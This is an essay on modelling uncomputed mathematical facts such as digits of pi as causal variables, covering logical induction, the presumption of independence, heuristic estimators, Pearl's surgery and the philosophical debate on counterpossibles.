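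Normality is neither necessary nor sufficient for the theorem. It concerns frequencies over all positions, and the Ackermann positions are so sparse that all of them could hold a 3 without affecting those frequencies. A normal number can also be easy to predict. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base ten, yet a short calculation gives the digit at any position one can write down.

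The theorem requires that 7s fill a tenth of the chosen positions, and also a tenth of every selection from them that an efficient procedure could make. Nobody has proved this for pi either, and *Logical Induction* presents the example as conditional on it. Someone who gives a 10% probability to an Ackermann digit being 7 is therefore relying on a conjecture about how hard pi is to predict, supported by the digits computed so far and by failed attempts to find a pattern in them.

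Some sequences of claims deserve a steady probability even though the share that are true never settles. *Logical Induction* describes a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block repeats one claim, that a particular far-off digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of one-half. But each block is larger than all the earlier ones together, so the overall share of true sentences swings up and down forever and is usually far from one-half, which makes her look badly calibrated.

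The theorem requires the frequencies to converge, so it doesn't apply to this sequence. A stronger theorem does apply, because it limits the total weight given to sentences that come up before earlier answers are known, so that a thousand copies of one claim count for about as much as one copy.

### Whether the ten per cent treats pi as random

In the 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, and David Krueger call it a fallacy to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random events. They say that logical inductors avoid this fallacy. Making the digit an exogenous random variable seems to be a clear example of what they criticise.

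The charge is fair against anyone who draws conclusions that hold only for chance events. Each roll of a die gives new information, but repeating a correct computation of the same digit does not. A modeller also can't infer that two uncomputed facts are independent because she calls both random, since both may follow from a third. Someone who really took a digit of pi for a random event would see no point in computing it, although, as *Logical Induction* points out, thinking can settle the digit but not how a coin landed.

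The objection doesn't apply to using 10% as a degree of belief or a betting price. In probability theory, a random variable is a quantity with a distribution over its values, and that distribution can represent ignorance as well as chance. If a biased coin decided which sentences in a sequence were true, the sequence would almost surely be pseudorandom in the theorem's sense, with a frequency equal to the coin's bias. A logical inductor would therefore end up with the same prices for it as for a hard deterministic sequence with the same frequency.

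A logical inductor and a modeller who writes "10% each" beside U can assign the same probabilities. Every efficient trader can bet against the inductor's prices, which change as the deductive process proves more, whereas the modeller's 10% changes only when she revises it.

### What the methods cost, and whether they give a joint distribution

A causal model needs probabilities for combinations of uncomputed facts as well as for each fact alone, because checking whether facts A and B are independent means checking whether P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Methods for assigning these probabilities differ in whether they cover combinations and in how much computing they require.

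| Method | Where the numbers come from | Computing cost | Joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Equal shares over a list of cases | Almost none | Yes, if the list covers the combinations |
| Hacking | The reasoner's own judgement | Checking the implications she knows | Coherent only as far as her knowledge goes |
| Gaifman | Judgement or frequencies, within a finite collection | Up to 2ᵏ combinations for k yes-or-no facts | Yes, over the collection |
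| Logical induction | Trading | Computable but impractical | Prices for every combination, fully coherent only in the limit |

A logical inductor sets a price for every sentence, including "A and B", so it appears to offer the most, but its prices on any given day may be inconsistent with each other. *Logical Induction* gives the example of an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" applies to two sentences and, on day 17, prices B at 0.01 and "A and B" at 0.12. Dividing the second price by the first would make the probability of A given B 1,200%, so the paper's definition of conditional probability caps it at 100%.

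The prices become fully coherent in the limit, but by then the price of every sentence about a digit of pi has gone to 0 or 1, so there is no uncertainty left to model. Before the limit, there are guarantees for regular families of sentences. For example, if the ten sentences giving the possible values of the digit at position Ack(n, n) form ten efficiently computable sequences, the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even though nobody has computed the digit. An inductor's prices also come to respect implications between such sequences.

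The reasoner can't in general find out how long she must wait for a provable sentence's price to get close to 1. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below 1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold. One could then decide whether any given sentence was provable by waiting for either a proof or a price at or below some threshold after the day given for it. No algorithm can decide this for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no such formula exists.

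A bounded reasoner can't direct the algorithm in *Logical Induction* towards a particular digit she cares about. *Logical Induction* presents the algorithm as a theoretical standard that isn't meant for practical use.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, such as bets on remote digits of pi, and estimates what it will gain. Roughly, they require the agent to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which options pay well, and to follow the hypotheses whose predictions hold up. They prove that such an agent learns to value pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. For example, if a ticket pays $1 when an unpredictable digit of pi is 7, the agent would come to value it at 10 cents. Because the agent estimates the value of options and not the probability of sentences,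 the theory doesn't supply the joint distribution that a causal model needs.

For a model with a handful of uncomputed facts, the modeller will usually set the probabilities herself, using frequencies where she has them and equal probabilities where she doesn't. If she uses prices from a logical inductor instead, she first has to make them consistent. For example, if each of the ten possible values of a digit is priced at 0.105, the prices add up to 1.05, and she can divide each by 1.05 to get 0.10. If B is priced at 0.01 and "A and B" at 0.12, she has to decide which price to distrust, because "A and B" can't be more probable than B.

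A full joint distribution over twenty yes-or-no facts gives a probability to every combination of answers. This takes 1,048,575 separate numbers, but only twenty if the facts are independent.

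## Checking whether an uncomputed fact can count as exogenous

Before the reasoner treats an uncomputed fact as exogenous, she has to check that it is independent of every other exogenous variable in her model, including physical ones such as whether a machine works. She can't assume this just because she has given the fact a probability.

The usual definition of independence, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), can't test whether a mathematical fact is exogenous for a logically omniscient reasoner. She gives every true statement probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so the equation always holds, and every statement is independent of every other and even of itself. The test is only informative for a reasoner who hasn't computed everything, so the definition has to specify how much computing that reasoner can do.

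### Independence within a computing budget

Suppose the reasoner has a body of knowledge K and can do t steps of computation. An uncomputed fact U is independent of V, relative to K and t, if learning the value of V and then doing t steps of computation would give her no reason to change her probabilities for U. U can count as exogenous if it is independent, in this sense, of all the model's other exogenous variables taken together.

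Variables can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group, so checking pairs is not enough. Suppose the variables are whether some far-off digit of pi is even, whether some far-off digit of e is even, and whether the sum of those two digits is even. If the reasoner learns one, she learns nothing about either of the others, but if she learns two, she can work out the third. Twenty facts form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 groups of two or more, so she can't examine every group.

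The definition also depends on what counts as a ground. One natural answer, from pseudorandomness, is that there is no ground if no test that runs within the budget finds a pattern. This is too strict for a single fact, because some very short program has the right value of U written into it and prints that value. With one pair of facts, the condition has to concern the methods that the reasoner could find from what she knows, and applying it takes judgement.

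For infinite families, the condition can be stated exactly. Suppose two sequences of claims, A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, …, are pseudorandom with frequencies p and q. They are independent for efficient reasoners if the sequence "A₁ and B₁", "A₂ and B₂", … is pseudorandom with frequency pq. In any efficiently chosen set of positions, Aᵢ is then true in a share pq/q = p of those where Bᵢ is true, so learning Bᵢ doesn't help predict Aᵢ. By the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "Aₙ and Bₙ" on day n also approaches pq.

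*Logical Induction* points out that a stricter efficiency limit than polynomial time, such as n² steps, would give inductors that run faster but detect fewer patterns. Two families that are independent for a reasoner with less computing time may be dependent for one with more.

### The ticket on a = b

Let a = 678 × 987 and b = 987 × 678. A reasoner hasn't worked out either product, and she gives each a 50% chance of being 669186 and a 50% chance of being 669168. If she makes a and b separate exogenous variables, the chance that they are equal is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. She therefore sells, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if a = b. Anyone who knows that multiplication commutes can buy it and make $0.50 for certain.

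The buyer doesn't need to know the product, unlike the bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi. The reasoner presumably learned at school that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and she can apply this in one step. She made the same mistake as the observer who treated two calculators' displays as independent.

This kind of mistake can also cost her money repeatedly. If she sells similar tickets on a thousand other pairs of products, she loses $500, whereas a buyer who profits from knowing digits of pi has to compute a new digit for each bet.

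Let H be a hexadecimal digit of pi, with a value from 0 to 15, and let L be its last bit, which is 1 if H is odd and 0 if H is even. A reasoner who treats H and L as independent gives "H = 7 and L = 0" a probability of 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32, even though L must be 1 when H is 7. She would also pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is odd and L is 0, which can never happen.

### Three repairs

If each fact determines the other by a calculation within her computational limits, the reasoner should merge them. The products a and b become a single node, and the ticket on a = b then costs $1. Merging also works for opposites, such as "n is prime" and "n is composite" for some n above 1, if one of the displays or bets uses the node with its values swapped.

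If one fact determines the other but not vice versa, she should make the second a function of the first. H determines L, but knowing L still leaves eight possible values for H, so H keeps its exogenous variable and L gets the equation L = H mod 2, with no uncertainty of its own. She could instead start with four independent bits and compute H from them. As with any reversed arrow, the probabilities stay the same and only the effect of surgery differs. Changing the last bit changes H only in the version that starts with bits.

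If neither fact determines the other but both depend on something else, she should add a common parent. Suppose a long calculation produces a whole number n, and she has no idea which. She gives "n is divisible by 6" a probability of 1/6 and "n is divisible by 10" a probability of 1/10. Both are true exactly when n is divisible by 30, which has probability 1/30, but treating them as independent gives 1/60. The common parent she needs is whether n is even. If n is even, the two facts are independent with probabilities 1/3 and 1/5, so the chance of both is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/30.

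Sometimes she can see from smaller cases that two facts are correlated without knowing why. She can still use a single exogenous variable whose value is the pair of answers, with a joint distribution taken from those cases. This gets the bets right, but she can't use it to work out how one fact would respond to surgery on the other.

### Assuming independence until a reason appears

Since nobody can search a million groups of facts for hidden connections, the reasoner needs a default. Mathematicians already have one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state it as a rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if we notice a connection. They credit Terence Tao with an earlier statement of the rule.

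They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About a fraction 1/ln x of the numbers near x are prime, and in that sense a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln² x. Summing this over the numbers up to one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

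Whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime have a common parent, because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and an odd number is prime with probability about 2/ln x, so the chance that both are prime is about 1/2 × (2/ln x)² = 2/ln² x, twice the 1/ln² x that independence gives. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, where independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Correcting for all the primes multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32, which raises the prediction to about 8,250 pairs below one million, compared with an actual count of 8,169.

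Tao's rule is to treat obviously correlated facts as independent given whatever causes the correlation, which is the same as giving them a common parent.

The rule fails badly for x and x + 1. Assuming independence, Christiano and colleagues get the same 1/ln² x, which implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The paper distinguishes two reasons for doubting such an estimate, which are chance and a connection that nobody has noticed. The probabilities allow for the chance that a stretch of numbers contains unusually few twin primes, but not for an unnoticed connection. Likewise, the joint distribution in a causal model doesn't allow for the possibility that its independence assumption is wrong.

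Still, the rule has a good record. In 1769 Euler conjectured that no three fourth powers of positive whole numbers sum to another fourth power. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments.

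### Why there is no general procedure

A mathematician estimating how many twin primes there are notices that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even and corrects for it, but nobody has a general procedure for making such corrections. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They think logical inductors don't meet this need, because an inductor wouldn't automatically raise its price for the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes when someone presents the argument above. Its prices would come to reflect such arguments only after many of their predictions had succeeded.

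The simplest candidate assumes that everything is independent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logical circuit in which three random bits pass through a few gates, and the last gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Treating every gate as independent gives the output a 30/64 chance of being 1, but the true chance is 16/64 because the two gates that feed the last one share an input.

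Christiano and colleagues show that one possible improvement, keeping track of the correlations people have pointed out and setting all the others to zero, can give impossible answers. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have correlation 0.9, as do Y and Z, and nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. If we set it to zero, the expected value of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't be negative on average.

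A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which a simple causal chain from X through Y to Z would imply. It gives an expected value of 0.42. A modeller who presumes independence should therefore presume it for the exogenous variables and let the graph determine the other correlations, instead of setting unknown correlations to zero one pair at a time. Christiano and colleagues can repair small cases like this one, but they know of no efficient method for cases where the unknown interactions involve many variables at once.

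"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly, they should respect proofs, and the order of the arguments shouldn't matter. The paper reports that no known estimator has all six.

Even a good estimator would be vulnerable to selective evidence. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we have no idea which, so our best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who knows the answers can choose valid arguments that mislead, and for some infinite sums such arguments could push the estimate up and down forever.

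Selection also matters when someone else chooses the uncomputed fact. Suppose a machine pays $100 if a digit of pi is a 7, and its operator chooses which digit to use. An honest operator picks a position blindly, so the chance of a 7 is 10%. A cheat computes a few digits first and picks one that isn't a 7. A reasoner who thinks he is equally likely to be either should put 5% on a 7, and learning that the digit is a 7 would prove that he is honest. His honesty doesn't affect pi, but it affects which position he chooses, so her causal graph needs an arrow from his honesty to "the digit at the chosen position".

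The same problem comes up in research on neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses structure to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights. It is still unknown whether this can match sampling for very deep or very narrow networks. For trained or adversarially chosen networks, according to the paper, the estimator would probably need access to the process that selected the weights.

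*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digits are computed, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the best guess for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. The full sum is 78. Computing one digit doesn't change the guesses for the others. If there were a reason to expect the estimate to fall as more digits were computed, the first estimate should have been lower.

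They then look for estimators whose errors across a range of problems are uncorrelated with a few chosen quantities. For the problem of estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator with this property is #P-hard. That means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, so nobody expects an efficient method. A bounded reasoner may therefore be unable to remove patterns from her errors even if she knows which few patterns to look for. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

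### A checklist

The reasoner can look for dependence by searching for an argument that connects the facts, or by computing smaller cases of the same kind and counting how often the answers go together. Counting can reveal a connection that she has no theory for. But with 10,000 pairs of yes-or-no answers, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.01, so she would probably miss a real correlation much smaller than 0.02. Counting also doesn't tell her which repair to use.

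| What to test | What a failure looks like | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Can a short calculation turn each fact into the other? | A ticket on a = b sells for less than $1 | Merge the nodes |
| Does one fact settle the other, but not the reverse? | An impossible combination, such as H = 7 and L = 0, has positive probability | Make one a function of the other |
| Do both facts depend on a third? | Divisibility by 6 and by 10 get a joint probability of 1/60 instead of 1/30 | Add a common parent |
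| Do several facts together settle another? | The sum of two digits stays uncertain after both digits are known | Make it a function of the others |
| Do the answers to smaller cases go together? | Joint frequencies differ from the product of the separate ones | Look for the reason, or use one variable for the pair |
| Did someone who knew the answers choose the facts? | The answers tend to favour whoever chose them | Add a variable for how they chose |

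A set of facts that passes every test may still be dependent. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats the digits of pi as uniformly random, while allowing that someone may later point out further structure. Ruling out every possible structure would take a proof, so the aim is to search for structure thoroughly.

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how much a later discovery can change an estimated probability. Using the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues estimate that a solution in positive whole numbers almost certainly exists, and that there should be about three with numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, but this had a probability of about 5%, so it isn't strong evidence against the presumption. However, there is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution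 comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues describe this case as unusual, and most of the corrections they work through are modest, but they also note that functions chosen because they look random seldom survive cryptographers' scrutiny. With a larger computing budget, the reasoner can run all her earlier tests and more. She will still find any dependence she found with a smaller budget, and some facts that passed before may now fail.

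## Carrying out the surgery, and whether it is coherent

Suppose the reasoner has checked a fact X and found it independent of the model's other exogenous variables. Let V stand for all those other variables together, and let Y be some outcome that depends on both, so that Y = f(X, V). Surgery sets X to x and leaves the distribution of V alone:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σᵥ P(v) · 1[f(x, v) = y]

Conditioning on X = x gives the same sum with P(v | X = x) in place of P(v). Since X and V are independent, those two probabilities are equal, and therefore

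P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y | X = x)

for every value x that has positive probability.

Pearl's general formula for surgery shows why independence matters. Let Z be the variables that X doesn't affect and Y the ones it may affect. After surgery on X, the combination (x, y, z) has probability P(x, y, z) / P(x | z). If X is independent of Z, the divisor is P(x), and the result is an ordinary conditional probability. If something in Z influences X, surgery and conditioning give different results. This happens with the forecast that matches a computation 80% of the time, which is evidence about the computation only when the reasoner learns it rather than sets it.

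The equality is reassuring for a reasoner who wants to intervene on a digit of pi. When she sets an exogenous digit to 7, every downstream variable takes a value it could have had if the digit had turned out to be 7. She doesn't have to override any equation she believes, because as far as she knows the digit may be 7.

It also means that surgery has so far added nothing to conditioning. The machine pays $100 on a 7 and works with probability 0.9, so she assigns probability 0.9 to the payment whether she conditions on a 7 or sets the digit to 7. If she only asked questions like this, she could condition and would not need surgery.

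### The machine that printed "odd"

Surgery starts to matter once the reasoner has seen something downstream of the fact. Suppose a machine works out whether a far-off digit of pi is odd or even and prints its answer, which is right with probability 0.9 in either case. The reasoner hasn't computed the digit and gives each parity a probability of 1/2. The machine prints "odd".

| Digit | Machine | Printout | Probability before reading | Probability after reading |
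|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd | right | "odd" | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| even | wrong | "odd" | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| odd | wrong | "even" | 0.05 | 0 |
| even | right | "even" | 0.45 | 0 |

If she now conditions on the digit being even, only the second row is left, so she is certain that the printout is "odd" and that the machine made a mistake.

She carries out the surgery in Pearl's three steps. First she updates on the printout, which leaves a probability of 0.9 that the machine is right. Then she sets the digit to even. Finally, she recomputes the printout. A machine that is right prints "even" for an even digit, so she gets "even" with probability 0.9.

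Both answers are correct, and they are useful for different things. If a mathematician tells her that the digit is even, she should condition and conclude that the machine made an error. But she can't find out by conditioning whether the printout depended on the digit, because the printout is "odd" whichever parity she conditions on, as if the machine had not used the digit.

The proof of equality fails here because it assumed P(v | x) = P(v). Before she read the printout, the digit and the machine's accuracy were independent. Now that she has read "odd", the digit is odd if and only if the machine was right, so conditioning on the digit being even changes her opinion of the machine, but surgery does not.

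In this example the probability that the machine is right stayed at 0.9, because a printout of "odd" is no evidence about the machine when both parities were equally likely. In other cases it can be. Suppose the machine reports whether the digit is a 7, is also right nine times in ten, and prints "yes". A correct "yes" had probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a mistaken one had 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the machine is now right with probability only 0.5. If she sets the digit to something other than 7, she gets a printout of "no" with probability 0.5, whereas skipping the updating step would have given 0.9.

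### Three meanings of "coherent"

A critic who calls this surgery incoherent could mean that the operation has no definite result, that its answers violate the laws of probability, or that the situation it describes could not exist.

Surgery has a definite result. Ibeling and Icard consider models whose variables can be ordered so that each variable's equation uses only earlier variables. Replacing one of the equations with a constant preserves the order, so the altered model still has exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables. This argument doesn't depend on why the variable had its old value, so it applies to a digit of pi as well as to the striking of a match.

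The one restriction is that she must set the variable to a particular value. Pearl shows why with a town of three restaurants. Taxi drivers take 80% of visitors to the first and 10% to each of the others, and someone asks where visitors would have gone if the drivers had avoided the first. If all drivers are alike, the obvious guess is 50% to each of the other two. But perhaps a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, and the rest go to the first eight times out of nine and otherwise to the second. Then 90% of visitors would end up at the second. For the same reason, "set the digit to an even number" is ambiguous in a model whose variable is the digit, since five digits are even. In the machine example, the variable is the parity itself, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

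If the reasoner starts from a coherent joint distribution, the answers also satisfy the laws of probability. Each setting of the exogenous variables determines what the machine would print if the digit were odd and what it would print if the digit were even. The probability of a counterfactual is the total probability of the settings that make it true. So the probabilities of "even" and "odd" under the same surgery add up to 1, and a counterfactual is never more probable than one it implies within the model. Ibeling and Icard give a complete set of axioms for such probabilities.

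She can't guarantee that the situation is logically possible, because one of the two parities contradicts the definition of pi and she doesn't know which. If she sets a digit to 7 when it is actually 4, then 4 = 7, so 0 = 3, and a machine that pays nothing pays $3. Anyone who kept deriving consequences would eventually reach the opposite of each of the model's answers. The model gives a single answer only because it omits the equations that connect the digit to the rest of arithmetic.

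The reasoner can still avoid situations she can see are impossible. Setting one exogenous fact is equivalent to conditioning on it, so it produces only combinations to which she gave positive probability before she saw any evidence. She loses that protection if she also sets variables she has derived from the fact. For example, the hexadecimal digit H has a last bit L, which is 1 when H is odd. The definition of surgery allows do(H = 7, L = 0), and the altered model has a unique solution and probabilities that sum to 1, although she knows that 7 is odd. Yudkowsky's rule against imagining worlds one can see to be contradictory is an extra requirement, and she has to apply it herself when she chooses what to set.

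### The case that every counterpossible is true

Many philosophers think the logical impossibility prevents these answers from describing what would have happened. Kocurek notes in the survey *Counterpossibles* that on standard theories of counterfactuals, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is vacuous, a view called vacuism. Timothy Williamson, the most thorough recent defender of vacuism, argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that all such conditionals are true, whatever their "then" clauses.

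One of his arguments starts from the premise that "if A had been so, B would have been so" concerns only the possible worlds where A holds. If there are no such worlds, nothing distinguishes one choice of B from another, so all counterfactuals that start from A must have the same truth value. One of them, "if A had been so, A would have been so", is trivially true, so they are all true.

Another argument, which Williamson takes from David Lewis, uses only logic. When people reason from a supposition, they accept whatever follows from what they have already derived under it. A contradiction implies everything, so if a contradiction had been true, everything would have been true.

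Mathematicians seem to reason this way. To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest. Then p! + 1 would be prime, because every prime would divide p! and so none could divide p! + 1. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Williamson points out that both conditionals belong to a good proof, although their conclusions contradict each other. A theory that made one of them false to keep impossible suppositions from having contradictory consequences would cast doubt on a standard form of proof.

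This leaves the many counterpossibles that seem plainly false. Williamson discusses "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". People reject it because they know that the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. Williamson thinks they are using a rule of thumb. They suppose the "if" clause, judge the rest on that supposition, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. Here they first conclude that 290 would not be divisible by 3, so they reject the conditional. But from the same supposition one can also deduce, in slightly more steps, that 290 is divisible by 3, so the verdict depends on which conclusion they reach first.

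He compares this to "every unicorn is hornless". That sentence sounds false but counts as true in modern logic because there are no unicorns to be counterexamples, a convention that logicians took centuries to get used to.

If Williamson is right, the reasoner's probabilities can't be probabilities that a counterfactual is true. In the earlier example, the machine should pay on a 7 and paid nothing. By surgery, the reasoner gives probability 0.89 to its having paid if the digit had been a 7. A vacuist holds that this counterfactual is true if the digit isn't a 7 and false if it is, since the machine didn't pay. The counterfactual's probability is therefore the probability that the digit isn't a 7, about 0.99. If the machine works only one time in a hundred, the probability by surgery is about 0.009, but the vacuist's is about 0.90. On Lewis's theory, the opposite claim, that the machine would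 have paid nothing, has probability 1 in both cases.

So the vacuist's figures don't measure how good the machine is, and a person deciding whether to rely on it couldn't use them. This doesn't refute vacuism, which is a theory of what certain English sentences mean, but it shows that either the reasoner is looking for something other than what those sentences express, or the sentences don't mean what vacuists think.

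### Impossible worlds

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) takes the second option. Its main example comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible by the classical methods. Berto and colleagues think it is false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.

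To make room for this, the account adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. At a possible world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way. At an impossible world, each sentence is true or false by stipulation, so "A and B" can be true where A is false. A counterfactual is true if its second part holds at all the worlds that are like the actual one except that the "if" clause is true. When the "if" clause is possible, only possible worlds count, so the ordinary logic of counterfactuals still applies. When the "if" clause is impossible, the account gives up the principle that whatever follows logically would also be true, which Lewis's argument needs.

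The main defence of impossible worlds is that they are useful, particularly for reasoning from impossible suppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* points out that Lewis defended possible worlds in the same way.

Williamson objects that the result is a patchwork, because counterfactuals would follow quite different rules depending on whether the "if" clause is possible. He also doubts that mathematical proofs would survive. Berto and colleagues can show that one step is safe, namely concluding that A is false from "if A had been so, B would have been so" and the falsity of B. Making the conditionals about the largest prime true is harder. Enough arithmetic must hold in the nearest impossible worlds for the proof to work, but not so much that every other conclusion follows too.

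The hard part is deciding which impossible worlds are nearest, and a causal model can help with that. Pearl shows that surgery amounts to a choice of nearest worlds. It moves the probability of each world that the intervention excludes to the worlds that agree with it on everything the intervened variable doesn't affect. For the machine that printed "odd", the excluded case is an odd digit with the machine right, which has probability 0.9. The digit doesn't affect whether the machine is right, so the 0.9 moves to the case of an even digit with the machine right, where the printout is "even". The other 0.1 stays where it is. The modeller thus replaces an unexplained notion of similarity with a list of variables and equations, though the answer then depends on which ones she listed.

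Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, draw a further distinction that matters for digits, between worlds that break only metaphysical necessities and worlds that break logic itself. Their example is "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal". They hold that someone who supposes this still reasons by classical logic, so they don't want to evaluate the conditional at a world where any logical law can fail. In their system, the usual deductions remain available as long as the supposition is logically possible.

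A false statement about a digit of pi, such as "the digit is a 7", contradicts only the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi taken together. A world where it is true could therefore obey classical logic, provided that some axiom or definition failed there. A causal model doesn't have to specify which, because the axioms aren't among its variables. Within the model's short list of sentences, "the digit is a 7" is as consistent as "the digit is a 4".

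### Possibilities the reasoner hasn't ruled out

One can use the model without settling this dispute by reading it as a description of what the reasoner can't yet rule out. Both parities are possible for all she knows, in Hacking's sense, even though one is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky understood his own diagrams this way.

Williamson leaves room for this reading. His paper is mainly about counterfactuals that aren't epistemic, that is, not about anyone's state of knowledge, although he suspects that some of his conclusions may extend further. He illustrates the difference with Hesperus and Phosphorus, which are both the planet Venus. The objective chance that Hesperus will explode tonight must equal the chance that Phosphorus will, but a person who doesn't know that they are the same planet can be more confident of one than of the other. A reasoner's 50% for an uncomputed parity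 is confidence of this kind, and a vacuist has no reason to object to it.

But answers about open possibilities depend on how the reasoner describes the facts. Suppose a second program computes the same digit by a formula she doesn't recognise, so that her model has two nodes for one fact. If she sets one node to even, the other doesn't change. Berto and colleagues accept something similar for counterfactuals in general. They think that if the Morning Star had not been the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, but that if the Morning Star had not been the Morning Star, logic would be mistaken instead. They attribute this difference to counterfactuals themselves, not to the speaker's ignorance. In the reasoner's case, the dependence on description plainly does come from ignorance, since she would merge the two nodes as soon as she saw that the formulas were equivalent.

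The reading also needs care once she has evidence. After the machine has printed "odd", the case of an even digit and a correct machine has probability 0. It is no longer an open possibility for her, yet surgery takes her to it. Only her observation of the printout rules it out, and counterfactuals normally set such observations aside, as when someone asks what would have happened if an unstruck match had been struck. Nothing she knows about mathematics rules it out until she computes the digit, and what surgery could mean after that is a separate problem.

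Her ignorance also affects how she should apply the rule of thumb Williamson describes. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that it leads people into error only if they also reject every pair of inconsistent statements under every supposition. Torza doubts that they do, because someone who supposes that a figure is a round square will accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza therefore proposes that people reject inconsistent pairs only under consistent suppositions, which would allow them to accept two opposite counterfactuals with the same impossible "if" clause, as vacuists recommend.

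The reasoner can't apply Torza's rule directly to "the digit is even", because she doesn't know whether this is consistent. If she refuses to suppose it until she has done the computation, she gets no answer in the cases where she wanted the method. Making the digit exogenous means treating both parities as consistent for now. For each setting of the model, she then accepts one printout and rejects the other.

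### Fixing a variable in a running program

A vacuist who wants to know how a machine would respond to a different digit needs a supposition that isn't impossible, for example that someone interferes with the program calculating the digit while mathematics stays the same. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines such an intervention exactly. It treats a program as a list of instructions that read and change the values of variables. To hold some variables fixed, the modified program first writes their chosen values into memory. Before each instruction, it then checks whether the current memory cell belongs to a fixed variable. If it does, the program continues to its next step as usual but leaves that cell unchanged.

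Suppose a certain digit of pi is 4. A program computes it by one formula and stores the result as D, then computes it again by another formula and stores the result as E. If D and E agree, the program prints the digit, and otherwise it prints "fault". Holding D at 7 makes the program print "fault", because the second calculation still gives 4. If the reasoner instead sets the abstract node for the digit to 7, both calculations give 7 and the program prints 7.

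The intervention on D describes something that could happen, such as a stuck memory cell. An engineer who wants to know whether the fault check works needs this supposition, and she can test the check by running the altered program. She can do so even if she already knows the digit, because her supposition contradicts nothing in arithmetic. But holding D at 7 does not affect any other device that computes the digit. To ask about those devices as well, the reasoner needs the abstract node, and intervening on it may require supposing something impossible.

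Holding a variable fixed can also change the course of a calculation, even at the value the variable would have reached anyway. In Icard's example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already on the way. When Alf is in trouble, each looks once, sees nobody going and sets off, so both go. But if Bea is on her way from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. This can't happen in a structural causal model. If setting A makes both B and C true, then setting A and B together must leave C true, because the equations have the same solution either way. A program runs in steps, so its result can depend on when a variable takes its value.

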